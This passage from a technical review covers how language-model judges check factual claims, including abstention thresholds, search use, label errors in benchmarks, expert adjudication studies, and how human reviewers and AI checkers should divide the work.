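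Badshah and colleagues tested the method on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets, using half to set the thresholds and half to measure the results, and repeated this with 100 random splits. At a tolerated error rate of 20%, Qwen3-8B could decide only 7% of the items from NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google users, without search and 82% with it.

Most of the improvement came from the search. Abstaining on 18% of the items lowered the error rate only from about 22% to about 18%.

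On another dataset, HotpotQA, some of the gain from search appeared even without search results. The same judge could decide 5% of the items from memory and 74% with search, but it could decide 57% when given the instructions for using search results and no results. Perhaps the different wording made it more likely to reject answers, many of which were wrong.

Searching only when necessary saves money and may also prevent some mistakes. Search made the judge less confident on 14% to 29% of the items, depending on the dataset. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions instead of judging answers, and found that search worsened 32% of the answers that GPT-OSS-120B got right without it. Searching every time raised GPT-5.5's score only from 0.85 to 0.86.

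### How strong the guarantee is

The Clopper–Pearson bound applies to a pair of thresholds chosen in advance. Badshah and colleagues' program tries many pairs and keeps the best, which makes a lucky result more likely. They also ran a strict version that accounts for every pair tried. The table shows the share of items that Qwen3-8B could decide with search under each version.

| Tolerated error rate | NQ-Open | NQ-Open, strict | TriviaQA | TriviaQA, strict |
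|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| 10% | 2% | 0% | 63% | 1% |
| 15% | 24% | 0% | 91% | 64% |
| 20% | 82% | 5% | 100% | 93% |
| 25% | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

The 82% on NQ-Open falls to 5% with the correction needed for a fully valid guarantee. Badshah and colleagues argue that this correction is far too cautious because neighboring thresholds accept almost the same items. In their tests, the average error rate stayed within the tolerated rate without it, which is good practical evidence for the simpler version but not a guarantee.

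At a tolerated error rate of 5%, which many users would want, the judge could decide almost none of the items under either version. The judges were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and a stronger one would probably do better. But answers from stronger models are harder to judge. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the answers, Qwen3-8B could decide only 47% of the NQ-Open items at a tolerated error rate of 20%.

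The labels came from another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which compared each answer with the reference answers. The guarantee therefore limits the judge's disagreement with that model, and the true error rate could be higher if both models make the same mistakes. When answers were instead labeled correct only if they matched the reference word for word, the share of NQ-Open items that the larger Qwen3-14B judge could decide fell from 81% to 11%. Exact matching rejects many correct answers that use different wording, so the lower figure isn't necessarily closer to the truth.

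The tolerated rate also counts misses and false alarms together. If 10% of a model's answers are wrong, a judge that confidently passes every answer still meets a limit of 20%. Someone who wants to catch errors should set a separate limit for the answers the judge passes.

All the answers were short replies to factual questions, so anyone applying the method to a long answer would first have to split it into claims. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

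About three months after the original searches, Badshah and colleagues repeated them for two of the datasets and found that many of the top results had changed. The old thresholds still kept the error rates within their limits, and the share of items decided hardly changed. A new judge, a new answering model or a different kind of question would require new labeled data. To notice a gradual decline in accuracy, a team can keep mixing items with known verdicts into the judge's regular work, as it can with the claims it sends to experts.

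## Experts, disputed labels and the division of work

As a judge improves, errors in the reference labels, like those Nahum and colleagues found, make up a larger share of its apparent mistakes. Suppose 5% of the labels in a test are wrong, and the judge's own mistakes are unrelated to them. If the judge is right 70% of the time, label errors account for about 11% of its apparent mistakes. The share rises to about 32% for a judge that is right 90% of the time and to about 84% for one that is right 99% of the time.

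Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, looked for label errors in four collections of claims about general news, climate and biomedical research. They sampled 40 system verdicts that contradicted the labels, and two annotators decided whether the system was wrong, the label was wrong or the case was debatable. Both annotators attributed 38% of these apparent mistakes to wrong labels or debatable cases. One debatable case was a sarcastic post about scientists proving that global warming is fake news. The post was labelled as refuted, as if it were meant literally.

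Both annotators were language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Models from the same company may misread the same claims, yet these two agreed on only 72% of the cases (kappa 0.55). With a sample of 40, the true share could be between about 24% and 53%. The result is a good reason to have people recheck the labels, though it doesn't reliably estimate how many are wrong.

### What a single annotator misses

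*Beyond Majority Vote* gives stronger evidence, because people made the final decisions. The study divided chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections into short sections and analyzed 1,741 that contained claims. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers marked the errors, with at least two people per answer. GPT-5 then judged each section without a source.

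The researchers sent 834 sections for adjudication:

- 402 on which the annotators disagreed
- 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged
- 35 in which the researchers expected a planted error but nobody had flagged one
- 8 that the annotators had flagged and GPT-5 had passed

General practitioners adjudicated all 834 sections, and so did a separate group of fact-checkers, who had to search for evidence. The table shows each checker's score against both sets of final labels.

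| Checker | Recall, doctors' labels | Recall, fact-checkers' labels | Precision, doctors' labels | Precision, fact-checkers' labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 21% | 20% | 87% | 75% |
| GPT-5, original run | 71% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-5, new runs | 67% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59% | 65% | 83% | 81% |

A single annotator missed about four in five errors. The original GPT-5 run had an advantage because its flags helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw, but the new runs and Gemini also found about three times as many errors as one annotator.

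The annotators unanimously marked an error in only six sections. Measured against their unanimous labels, GPT-5's precision was 2%, so without adjudication, almost all the errors it flagged would have looked like false alarms.

The doctors' labels probably overstate the number of errors. Before the doctors saw any comments from the annotators or GPT-5, they marked an error in 65% of their judgments. They then read the comments, which they were told to assume were correct, and reconsidered the sections they had passed or could not judge. The share with errors rose to 85%. The fact-checkers, who were not told to assume this, still found errors in 596 of the 834 sections and disagreed with one another on 66 more, so the annotators had clearly missed many errors. But the fact-checkers also read the comments before they searched.

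Medical training did not seem to make annotators better at finding errors. Of the errors the doctors labelled, the medical professionals who did the first round found 12%, the students 22% and the AI researchers 37%. The students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on what they knew. The groups checked different sections, so the comparison is rough.

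The adjudicators also disagreed with each other at times. When two doctors judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but in nearly all of those cases both saw an error, so their agreement was barely better than chance. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time. A second expert's verdict would therefore have changed some of the final labels.

The researchers repeated the procedure on MedExpert, an existing collection of chatbot answers with expert labels. Doctors reviewed 65 sections that GPT-5 had flagged and the original experts had not, and found errors in 51 (78%). They also reviewed 59 sections that the experts had flagged and GPT-5 had passed, and found no error in 27. Some of these disputes come from different definitions of an error, since MedExpert's labelers concentrated on errors that could harm a patient. Other errors the labelers missed looked dangerous even by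 that standard, such as a false statement about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test during pregnancy.

### Specialists who check claims in their own field

Doctors in general practice may not know much about cystic fibrosis. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (*DeepFact*, 2026) tested people with much narrower expertise on a harder task. They recruited doctoral students who had published in their field. AI systems wrote long research reports on the students' questions, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. A difficult claim could take hours to check, because the evidence might be spread over several papers.

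The test set had 621 claims from 15 reports. Huang and colleagues hid 143 claims among them whose correct verdicts they already knew. They made 120 of these false by altering a sentence from a report. In one, they swapped the two papers cited for different findings. In another, they changed one antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The other 23 were narrow statements that a model and then a person had checked against the cited source. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

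Working alone, the specialists were right about 60.8% of the hidden claims. Huang and colleagues then changed their task from labeling claims to settling disputes:

1. An AI checker searches the literature and gives a verdict on each claim, with evidence and reasons.
2. If the verdict differs from the current label, the specialist compares the arguments for each.
3. The specialist changes the label only if the checker has the stronger argument.
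4. The researchers score the checker against the revised labels.

The specialists did this three times, with a stronger checker each time.

| Round | AI checker | Claims that needed expert work | Hidden claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 90.9% |

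The three rounds of disputes together took about half as much expert time as the first round of labeling.

### What the rise from 60.8% to 90.9% means

Eighty-four percent of the hidden claims were false, so the specialists' 60.8% accuracy does not mean that they get two in five claims wrong in ordinary work. Rejecting every claim unread would have scored 84%, higher than the specialists' score after the first round of disputes.

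The specialists judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly at first. Since 23 of the claims were true and 120 were false, they caught between 64 and 87 of the false ones, a recall of 53% to 73%. If they caught only 64, they passed every true claim, and they would have been right about 87% of the time on a set in which 27% of the claims are unsupported. That was the share among the test claims that Huang and colleagues had not altered. The share in a typical report is probably lower, because the researchers oversampled claims that an automatic checker had flagged.

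The specialists' improvement is more certain than their starting point. By the end, they judged 130 hidden claims correctly, so they caught at least 107 of the 120 false ones, or 89%, which raised their recall by at least 16 percentage points. It is less clear whether they also became too suspicious, since they could have wrongly rejected up to 13 of the 23 true claims. Some of the gain may also come from extra time, because the specialists saw the same claims repeatedly.

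### How much better the new checker is

Huang and colleagues built DeepFact-Eval, the checker used in the last two rounds. It reads the whole report for context, finds and summarizes relevant documents, and then searches each one for the details the claim depends on. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again. The short search excerpts VeriScore relies on seldom settle a claim about technical research.

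With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval matched 83.4% of the final labels. Four older methods matched between 52.5% and 58.5%, and the best general research agent, GPT-Researcher, matched 69.1%. DeepFact-Eval cost about $1.16 per claim, compared with $0.18 for GPT-Researcher. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowered its cost to $0.21 and its accuracy to 76.3%.

These leads may overstate DeepFact-Eval's advantage, because it had helped to change the labels and the older methods had not. But none of the other methods beat it on the hidden claims, whose correct verdicts were fixed in advance.

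DeepFact-Eval also contradicted 90 of 200 labels from ExpertQA, a collection in which experts had rated AI answers, even though the sample included only ratings of "definitely correct" or "definitely incorrect". New experts rechecked 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. These experts were allowed to use language models in their research, so some may have repeated a model's mistake.

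### Whether an explanation helps or misleads

A person who settles disputes has to read arguments written by a machine, and a wrong argument can be convincing. Huang and colleagues recorded how often this happened. Their percentages match the first round of disputes and correspond to these numbers of hidden claims:

| Specialist alone | AI checker | Specialist afterwards | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
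| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The checker corrected 32 of the specialists' mistakes and led them to abandon 4 correct verdicts. Those 4 are 17% of the 23 cases in which the specialist was right and the checker was wrong, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 37%. The 16 claims that both got wrong were a bigger problem, because there was no disagreement for the specialist to settle.

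People without such expertise may be easier to persuade. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions after seeing a language model's answer. When the model explained its answer, they were more likely to adopt it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

Explanations may do less harm when people can check them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) summarizes the experiment by Warren and colleagues, in which crowd workers had two source documents beside the AI's verdict. Explanations did not make these workers rely more on wrong verdicts, and some workers used the documents to recognize misleading explanations. Jain's workers also had the evidence, but the checker's wrong verdicts still misled them.

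The safest order is therefore to show the expert the claim and the evidence, record the expert's verdict, and only then reveal the judge's argument. The expert should not know whether an argument comes from a person or a model. It also helps to include a few persuasive but false objections to true claims, because planted errors alone can't show whether the expert accepts every objection.

### What to leave to the judge

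A language-model judge should check every answer first, because it is cheap to run and finds errors that annotators miss. Whether a human also needs to review its verdict depends on the evidence and on how well the judge's confidence predicts its accuracy.

Poor evidence can make a model judge less accurate than no evidence at all. Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 63 real-world claims with and without evidence. It was right on 81% of them without evidence, 87% with evidence chosen by people, and only 38% with passages from a simple keyword search. The claims came from published fact-checks, some of which Claude may have seen in training, so its accuracy without evidence may be lower on new claims.

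In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI checker's confidence was a good guide to which sentences people should check. They ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and measured confidence as the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority. On the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or less, the checker was right 60.5% of the time, while the human raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Sending only those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%. When people also saw the checker's search results and quotations, accuracy reached 91.3%.

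The same approach barely helped in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, which covered factual questions, reading and deception detection. GPT-5 mini alone was right on 68.9% of the items, and accuracy rose to 69.3% when people took over some of them. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the items, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

Before sending uncertain items to people, a project should check on a labeled sample of such items that those people do better than the judge. If they don't, the project needs better-qualified people or more time per item. The thresholds that Badshah and colleagues calculate from labeled data can help decide which verdicts count as uncertain.

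### What to send to people

The following division is a reasonable starting point:

| Item | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The judge has good evidence and is confident | The judge, with random rechecks | Checking everything by hand costs too much, and one annotator misses many errors |
| The judge is unsure or lacks evidence | A fact-checker who has time to search | A better search may settle the claim |
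| The judge and an annotator disagree | A fact-checker, then a subject expert if the sources don't settle it | Either of them may be right |
| An error could cause serious harm | A subject expert, even if everyone agrees | The judge and the annotators can miss the same error |
| Experts disagree after seeing the same evidence | Nobody: the item stays marked as disputed | A forced label would hide a real difference of opinion |

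Fact-checkers review answers before subject experts do, partly because experts cost more. In the medical study, fact-checkers earned about $30 an hour and doctors $130. A fact-checker can find a published dosage, but deciding whether advice to wait a day before calling a doctor is safe may require clinical experience.

If there are too many disputes, experts can settle a random share of them. Huang and colleagues calculated that if the specialists had settled three-quarters of the disputes in each round, final accuracy on the hidden claims would have been 89.5% instead of 90.9%. With half it would have been 85.3%, and with a quarter 76.2%.

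### Rechecking items on which everyone agrees

Some errors never cause a dispute, so experts also need to check a random sample of the items that everyone passed. Suppose a judge and an annotator both check the same 1,000 claims. An expert rechecks the 150 that at least one of them flagged and confirms 60 errors, 45 of which the judge had found. The judge's recall appears to be 45/60, or 75%.

The expert then rechecks 100 of the 850 claims that both had passed and finds 4 errors. That suggests about 34 errors among the 850, which makes 94 in total. The judge's recall is therefore closer to 45/94, or 48%. Because the sample is only 100 claims, recall could be anywhere from about 31% to 61%, which is still well below 75%.

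The sample can include extra claims of a dangerous kind, such as drug doses. The calculation must then weight each kind of claim by its share of all the claims that passed, or the estimated error rate will be wrong.

### Recording changed labels

When an expert changes a label, the old one should stay on record with the reason for the change. For the claim about the museum director in the earlier example, the record might look like this:

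| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Ruth Calder is the director of the Tarn Mill Museum |
| Old label | Supported, based on an old staff page |
| New label | False, because Calder retired last year |
| Evidence | A dated copy of the current staff page |
| Source of the dispute | The judge's name and version |
| Decision | The expert's verdict before and after reading the judge's argument |
| Label set | Version 2, with the date of the change |

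The reason matters because it distinguishes a labeling mistake from a change in the facts. If Calder was still the director when the first annotator checked, the old label was correct then, and a judge that agreed with it at that time was also correct.

Researchers should state which version of the labels they used for each published score. When the labels change, they should rescore every judge in the comparison on the same version, which requires only the judges' saved verdicts.

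Repeated corrections can also bias the labels toward the judge that raises the disputes. Huang and colleagues plan to have experts recheck their labels whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts, and to keep testing the process with hidden claims. Using disputes from several unrelated judges would reduce the bias further. A judge's final score should come from a separate set of claims whose labels it did not help change.
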